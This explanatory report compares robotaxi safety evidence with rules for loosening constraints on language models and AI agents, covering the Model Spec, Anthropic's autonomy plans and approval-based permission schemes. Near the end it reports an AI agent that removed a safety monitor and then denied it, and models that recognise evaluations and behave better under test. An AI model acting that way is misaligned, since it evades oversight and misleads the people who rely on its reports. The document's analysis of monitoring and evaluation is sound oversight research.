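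Deaths are still the hardest outcome to assess, and Waymo's comparison combines them with serious injuries. If none of its roughly three serious crashes had been fatal, the upper bound on its death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. The bound would be 1.75 with one death and 2.32 with two. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for city streets because it includes freeways and rural roads. The large reduction in serious-injury crashes suggests that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths too, but the death count is not yet enough to confirm this.

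### How three companies removed the driver

Waymo could not have had most of this evidence when it removed its safety drivers, because the evidence comes from driving without them. In 2023, when it reached a million driverless miles, Waymo pointed to earlier road data, reconstructions of fatal crashes and tests of collision avoidance. It also said that two collisions over those miles were serious enough to report to the police. An average American driver would have about 3.3 police-reported crashes over that distance, with a 36 per cent chance of two or fewer. The first million miles were therefore a reasonable start but didn't show that the cars were safer than human drivers. Waymo's much stronger comparisons came as it continued to expand.

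Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was operating in San Francisco at the same time. In April 2023, it reported that over their first million driverless miles, its cars had been in less than half as many collisions as human drivers in comparable conditions. In August, California's utilities commission allowed it to charge for rides across the city at any hour.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. It said that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise then halted driverless operation nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

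A low collision rate over a million miles could not have ruled out a fault in how the car responds after hitting a pedestrian. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers have about one pedestrian injury crash per 3 million miles, so such a fault would rarely have had a chance to appear. A developer has to look for it in simulation or on a test track. California's 2026 rules require a safety case to cover the response after a crash.

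The DMV also didn't wait for enough crashes to estimate a crash rate. One crash revealed a specific fault, and doubts about Cruise's account of it made the company's other evidence less reliable. Driverless test mileage in California fell from 3.27 million to 0.55 million in the next reporting year, according to California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Cruise's absence probably explains part of the fall.

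Tesla runs its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, outside California's permit system. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, announced in January 2026 that the cars would no longer carry safety monitors, but the change took months. In August, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reported signs that the whole Austin fleet was running without monitors.

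Before the change, Tesla had published safety statistics for Full Self-Driving (Supervised), a driver-assistance system in customers' cars. Like the disengagement-era test miles, these statistics measure the software and human driver together. They also include many highway miles. Only 36 per cent of the miles in Tesla's November 2025 report were off the highway, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical newsletter article. A low crash rate under those conditions is weak evidence about the safety of a taxi that drives through a city alone.

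James (2026) reported in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla's unsupervised mileage grew from 380,000 miles in late July to more than a million by 3 September. On Waymo's benchmark for Austin, human drivers would have about 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, including 0.17 serious ones. They would have only a 4 per cent chance of driving a million miles without an injury, so doing so would be fairly good evidence of a lower injury rate than theirs. But it would be almost no evidence about the rate of serious crashes, because human drivers would have an 84 per cent chance of driving that far without a serious injury.

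In September, Tesla began using the Cybercab, a car designed as a robotaxi. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, counted eight crashes in its first two months. The crashes were less serious than the total might suggest. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened in driverless service at no more than about 8 kilometres an hour, and the two with reported injuries happened in faster tests with a driver. Federal reports also include minor contacts that human drivers would rarely report to the police.

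Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than mileage for both the robotaxis and the supervised system. For the supervised system, part of the rise could come from a shift towards city driving, which reached 42 per cent of miles in Tesla's October 2026 report. To tell whether the robotaxis are getting safer, an outsider would need their crashes and miles for each software version, separated by road type and by whether anyone was supervising.

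## Loosening rules for language models and AI agents

Language model developers rarely relax a constraint partway through a training run. They usually finish training a model and then decide what it may do, or they change the rules for the next version. Users make similar decisions when they let an AI agent (a model that can run programs, edit files or send messages) act without asking first.

Evidence about a finished model is simpler in one respect, because the model doesn't change during testing, so every result concerns the same policy. HC-RLHF, which tests a language model against a limit on average harm, relies on this. But the next version is a new policy, and someone has to decide how much of the earlier evidence still applies to it.

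The limits take two forms. A permission sits outside the model, like a shield. For example, an agent can't send email until somebody gives it access. A written rule about behaviour becomes part of the policy through training. A user can withdraw a permission in seconds, but a developer who wants to restore a dropped rule may have to retrain the model.

### OpenAI's written rules

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. It contains a few hard rules that users can't change, such as a ban on helping to make bombs, and many defaults that they can. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explained that some of the rules make up for models' limited intelligence, and that models need fewer of these rules as they improve. For example, the Spec advised earlier models to show their working before answering a difficult calculation.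 Later models learned to do this through reinforcement learning.

In October 2026, OpenAI retired most of the Model Spec's detailed style guidance and reorganized the rest around five values. The model should be faithful to people's intentions, minimize harm, be honest and open, support people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), style should now adapt to people's preferences, but stronger defaults remain. For instance, the model can argue for one side if a user asks it to, but not merely because it thinks the user would like to hear it.

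OpenAI loosened these rules because its models had become more capable. This is closest to a performance threshold, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a score or a cut-off. Capability seems a reasonable basis for loosening style rules, since a clumsy answer does little harm. It would be a poor reason to relax a safety rule, because a more capable model can do more damage when it makes a mistake. OpenAI itself argues that clear rules matter more as models become more capable and act more independently, and that intelligence alone can't settle disagreements about values.

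The safety rules changed much less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. The main loosening concerns side effects, such as an agent deleting files it was supposed to leave alone. The rule about controlling side effects used to have the highest level of authority. Users can now explicitly override it, although this may make little difference in practice. The new version is more explicit that the model should support attempts to correct it or shut it down, should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task, and should treat the side effects of its actions as real even when a task looks like a test.

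OpenAI could use measurements to make decisions like these. It has published test scenarios that measure how closely its models follow the Spec, and it could run similar tests with one rule removed. If a model still shows its working when nothing tells it to, it doesn't depend on the rule. The test would have to be fairly large, though, and the published scenarios cover the whole Spec with a small number of examples. A model that passed ten out of ten scenarios for one rule could still have a true failure rate as high as 26 per cent.

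Deleting a rule from the document also doesn't immediately change any model. In *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, Constantin (2026) reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

### Autonomy that grows with trust

Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. In it, the company says it expects to let AI systems take a wider range of actions independently as trust in their values and behaviour improves. It considers giving them irrevocable power over high-stakes matters a much larger step.

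This is a commitment to loosen on evidence rather than by date. But it sets no tolerance or measure of trust, so an outsider couldn't check whether a particular increase in autonomy was justified. A measure would also be hard to define. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Model Spec, which consists mainly of rules for action, and broken rules are easier for an evaluator to count than failures of virtue.

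Relaxation rules benefit from distinguishing revocable from irrevocable power. If a developer can withdraw a permission after the first sign of trouble, the harm from wrongly granting it is limited to what happens before then. Granting a permission that nobody can withdraw requires much stronger evidence, because the harm has no such limit.

Users of AI agents already loosen constraints as they gain experience. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic reported that new users of Claude Code, its programming agent, let the agent carry out every action without approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They seem to have switched from approving each step to watching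 and stepping in.

Each of these users applies a private threshold, and some have much stronger evidence than others. Somebody who has seen no serious damage in 50 sessions can be 95 per cent confident that it occurs in fewer than 5.8 per cent of sessions. After 750 sessions, the bound falls to 0.4 per cent. These bounds hold only if the user would have noticed the damage and the agent stayed the same, but the developer has probably replaced the model at least once over 750 sessions. The comparison between new and experienced users may also exaggerate the effect of experience, because people who distrust an agent are less likely to reach 750 sessions.

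### A wait before a model helps to build the next one

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a rule based mainly on time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines a law for companies that build the most advanced models. Its "speed limit" concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to improve the next generation of models. A model significantly more capable than earlier ones would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before doing this work.

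A pure fixed schedule would let the model start on day 61 whatever had happened before then. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes and discusses several checks that Amodei's plan adds. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the model, and independent evaluators would work inside the company with roughly the same access as employees. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, and an agency could make the wait much longer. According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026), a model that reached one of the plan's capability thresholds also could not go ahead without matching improvements in safety and security.

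The result resembles a minimum wait followed by a test, except that "unacceptable risk" has no numerical threshold. California's rules for driverless cars similarly leave "unreasonable risk" unquantified. Lifland supports giving the government this power but expects disputes over judgement calls, because the science of risk assessment is still immature.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter, fixed wait as an experiment. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though safety and security staff can use it. Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, and will extend that delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).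 The training delay therefore combines a date with a judgement about evidence.

How much evaluators learn during a waiting period depends on what they do in it. Suppose they want 95 per cent confidence that the model does something seriously harmful in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks. They need about 30,000 independent tasks with no serious harm, which means about 2,140 tasks a day over 14 days, 500 a day over 60 days, or 333 a day over 90 days. Automatic checks could handle any of these rates, but human reviewers would struggle with even the lowest if they had to read through hours of an agent's work for each task.

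Waiting also gives delayed harm time to appear, as in drug trials. If security holes left by the model take 30 days on average to be found, and the delays are exponentially distributed, 37 per cent of the holes from the first day would be found within 14 days, 86 per cent within 60 and 95 per cent within 90.

However, during the wait the model doesn't do the work whose risk matters most. Evaluators who watch it fix security problems learn little about how it would behave while designing its successor's training. They could learn more by giving it realistic research tasks and discarding the results. But if the model's work would introduce a subtle flaw into its successor, the flaw can't show up until the successor exists, after the wait has ended. Evaluators would therefore need to keep monitoring the model after it starts this work and have some way to stop it.

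Amodei's second reason for the wait is to slow development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies should improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. Two analyses used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate how much the wait would delay AI milestones. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the delay to superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, and Lifland estimated the delay to two earlier milestones.

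| Waiting period | AI research fully automated (Lifland) | Nearly all white-collar work automatable (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later (for 60 days) |

The delays are short because researchers can continue with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Both analyses use the same forecasting model, so neither independently confirms the other, and Lifland describes his estimates as highly uncertain. Still, the estimated delays are much shorter than the extra "year or two" that Amodei, in his first essay, says could greatly reduce the risk.

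Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calculates a similar figure. If Claude needs six more generations to become uncontrollable, and no progress happens during the waits, six 14-day waits add 84 days. He thinks Anthropic should stop instead. Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland's group would pause as soon as possible and seek an international agreement. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to learn to build such systems safely, and a waiting period can't resolve that disagreement.

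### Permissions earned through corrections

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), a research proposal, states its rule for loosening constraints much more exactly. It describes an agent that learns a professional's way of working and earns permissions separately for each skill. For example, the agent might draft invoices without supervision while a person still checks everything it writes to clients.

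| Tier | What the agent may do | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Study recorded work, without producing anything | Guides its conclusions |
| L0 | Write drafts in isolation | Reviews every draft |
| L1 | Write drafts intended for use | Approves each one before it takes effect |
| L2 | Act independently | Steps in for exceptions |

The agent leaves the observation tier after a set number of sessions if a person authorizes it. After that, the rule depends on the correction rate ρ, the share of outputs in a window of N that needed a human correction. The agent moves up a tier only if

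ρ(now) < ρ(three windows ago), ρ(now) ≤ τ, and a person approves the move

where τ is the highest acceptable correction rate. If the organization has a reliable automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must also score above a minimum. Moving down requires no approval. The system demotes a skill automatically when its correction rate passes a higher limit or when the agent's inputs look too unfamiliar. This follows the principle that loosening should require stronger evidence than tightening.

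The correction rate avoids the action aliasing that shields can cause, because the reviewer sees the agent's own draft and each correction counts as a mistake. In single-step tasks, at least, the agent's drafts at L1 are the ones it would have sent at L2. In longer tasks, each correction changes what the agent faces next, so its later drafts may differ from what it would have sent at L2.

The rule is a performance threshold and has the usual weakness of small windows. Suppose N is 50 and τ is 2 per cent, so one correction is acceptable. An agent that makes mistakes in 6 per cent of its outputs would meet this condition 19 per cent of the time. If the reviewer noticed only half of the mistakes, the agent would meet it 56 per cent of the time.

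A tired reviewer can also make an agent appear to improve. If the reviewer goes from catching 90 per cent of mistakes to catching 45 per cent, the correction rate halves even though the agent is no better. To guard against this, Weber and Taneja recommend monitoring how carefully reviewers work and occasionally planting mistakes to see whether they notice. These checks require many planted mistakes, because a reviewer who catches 18 of 20 could still be missing up to 28 per cent of mistakes.

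The requirement to improve also prevents an agent that needed no corrections in either window from moving up, because its count can't fall below zero. Once a skill reaches L2, people look at fewer outputs, so the corrections that should trigger a demotion may become rarer just when mistakes begin to have real effects. Catching those mistakes then depends more on the automatic quality checks.

Weber and Taneja's small pilot tested the quality scores, but no agent earned a promotion. One language model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, and a second model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities. The average was 0.717 when the first model could only look things up in the professional's documents, and 0.957 after the researchers had turned those documents into explicit guidance. When the prompts moved to a new topic, the average fell only slightly, to 0.930, but the scores were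 0.870 for staying within safe limits and 0.770 for practical usefulness. Weber and Taneja's system tracks each quality separately because an average can hide low scores like these, as it did for the humanoid that never lifted its foot. Switching to another way of generating answers brought the average back to 0.957.

An organization could turn the rule into a certificate, for a tolerance of 0.01, by requiring 299 consecutive outputs without a mistake before each promotion. For 20 skills, that is 5,980 carefully reviewed outputs per tier. Learning would have to stop during the test, because the system stores each correction and uses it to steer later answers, which changes the agent as it works.

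### Learning what a person will accept

A different approach tries to predict which actions the user would approve. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (2026) models a person's risk tolerance from the requests they approve and deny. A simple model of this general kind, much simpler than a real system would need, shows how that can work. Let r be the estimated risk of an action on a scale from 0 to 10, and θ the person's tolerance on the same scale. Then

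Pr(approve) = 1 / (1 + exp(r − θ))

Approving a risky action raises the estimate of θ, and denying a mild one lowers it. Suppose the estimate settles at 6 and the agent may act without asking whenever the predicted chance of approval is at least 95 per cent. The agent then acts alone on anything with a risk of up to 6 − ln 19, or about 3.1, and asks about the rest.

This would spare the user many routine questions, but it would work badly for a person who clicks "approve" every time. With no denials in the record, a higher θ always fits the data better, so the program would treat the person as accepting any risk. A designer can prevent this with a cautious starting assumption about θ. The agent also gets no new answers about actions it has stopped asking about, so it would have to keep asking about a few of them at random to find out whether the person had changed their mind.

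*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) identifies two obstacles to learning risk attitudes from people's judgements, which are unreliable and depend on the domain. Somebody who lets an agent reorganize their photographs may not want it to touch their bank account, so a single value of θ would not suit both tasks.

More fundamentally, a user's approval doesn't show that a command is safe. A user who doesn't understand that a command will erase a database may approve it, and the model will learn that the user tolerates such commands. Because a rule of this kind is a threshold on predicted approval, it can limit how often the agent does something its user would have refused, but it doesn't limit the violation rate.

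### Why certificates are harder here

The warehouse robot does one job in one building, whereas people can ask a language model for almost anything. OpenAI points out that no training process can cover every situation that arises in real use, and that some appear only at large scale. Suppose a kind of request that causes a serious failure appears in 1 in 100,000 conversations. A test of 10,000 randomly chosen conversations has only a 9.5 per cent chance of including one. A service with 10 million conversations a day would receive about 100 such requests daily. Some users also deliberately look for requests that get past the safeguards, so failures may be far more common in their conversations than in ordinary ones.

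Violations can also go unnoticed. A collision is obvious, but a false statement in a long report may mislead its reader without anyone finding out, and an insecure line of code may do no harm until somebody exploits it. An agent can also interfere with monitoring. According to Constantin, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. If the detector depends on the agent's cooperation, a record with no detected violations may be very weak evidence of safety.

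*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models can often distinguish tests from real use, so a model may behave better during testing than after deployment.

Evidence from real use helps with all three problems. The tasks are ones people bring to the model, and a random audit of finished work doesn't require a staged test that the model might recognize. Reviewers who found no violations in 3,000 randomly chosen conversations could be 95 per cent confident that the rate was below 0.1 per cent. The service with 10 million conversations a day could still have up to 10,000 violations daily. A developer could therefore use automatic classifiers to search all conversations for rare, severe cases and random audits to estimate what the classifiers miss. Amodei's embedded evaluators could do the same for a company's internal use, which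 the public never sees. This evidence is available only after some exposure, so it suits permissions that the developer can widen gradually and withdraw quickly.

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Amodei considers the ability to look inside a model one of the factors that determine whether its developers keep control of it. If researchers can find the internal signal that a model produces when it recognizes a test, they can suppress the signal and see whether its behaviour gets worse. They can also look for signs of deception that don't appear in its answers. Unlike a count of clean episodes, these methods provide evidence about why a model behaved well. But a method for detecting deception may miss some cases, and researchers can measure how often it does only on models they already know to be deceptive, so for now such findings are a better reason to refuse a permission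 than to grant one.
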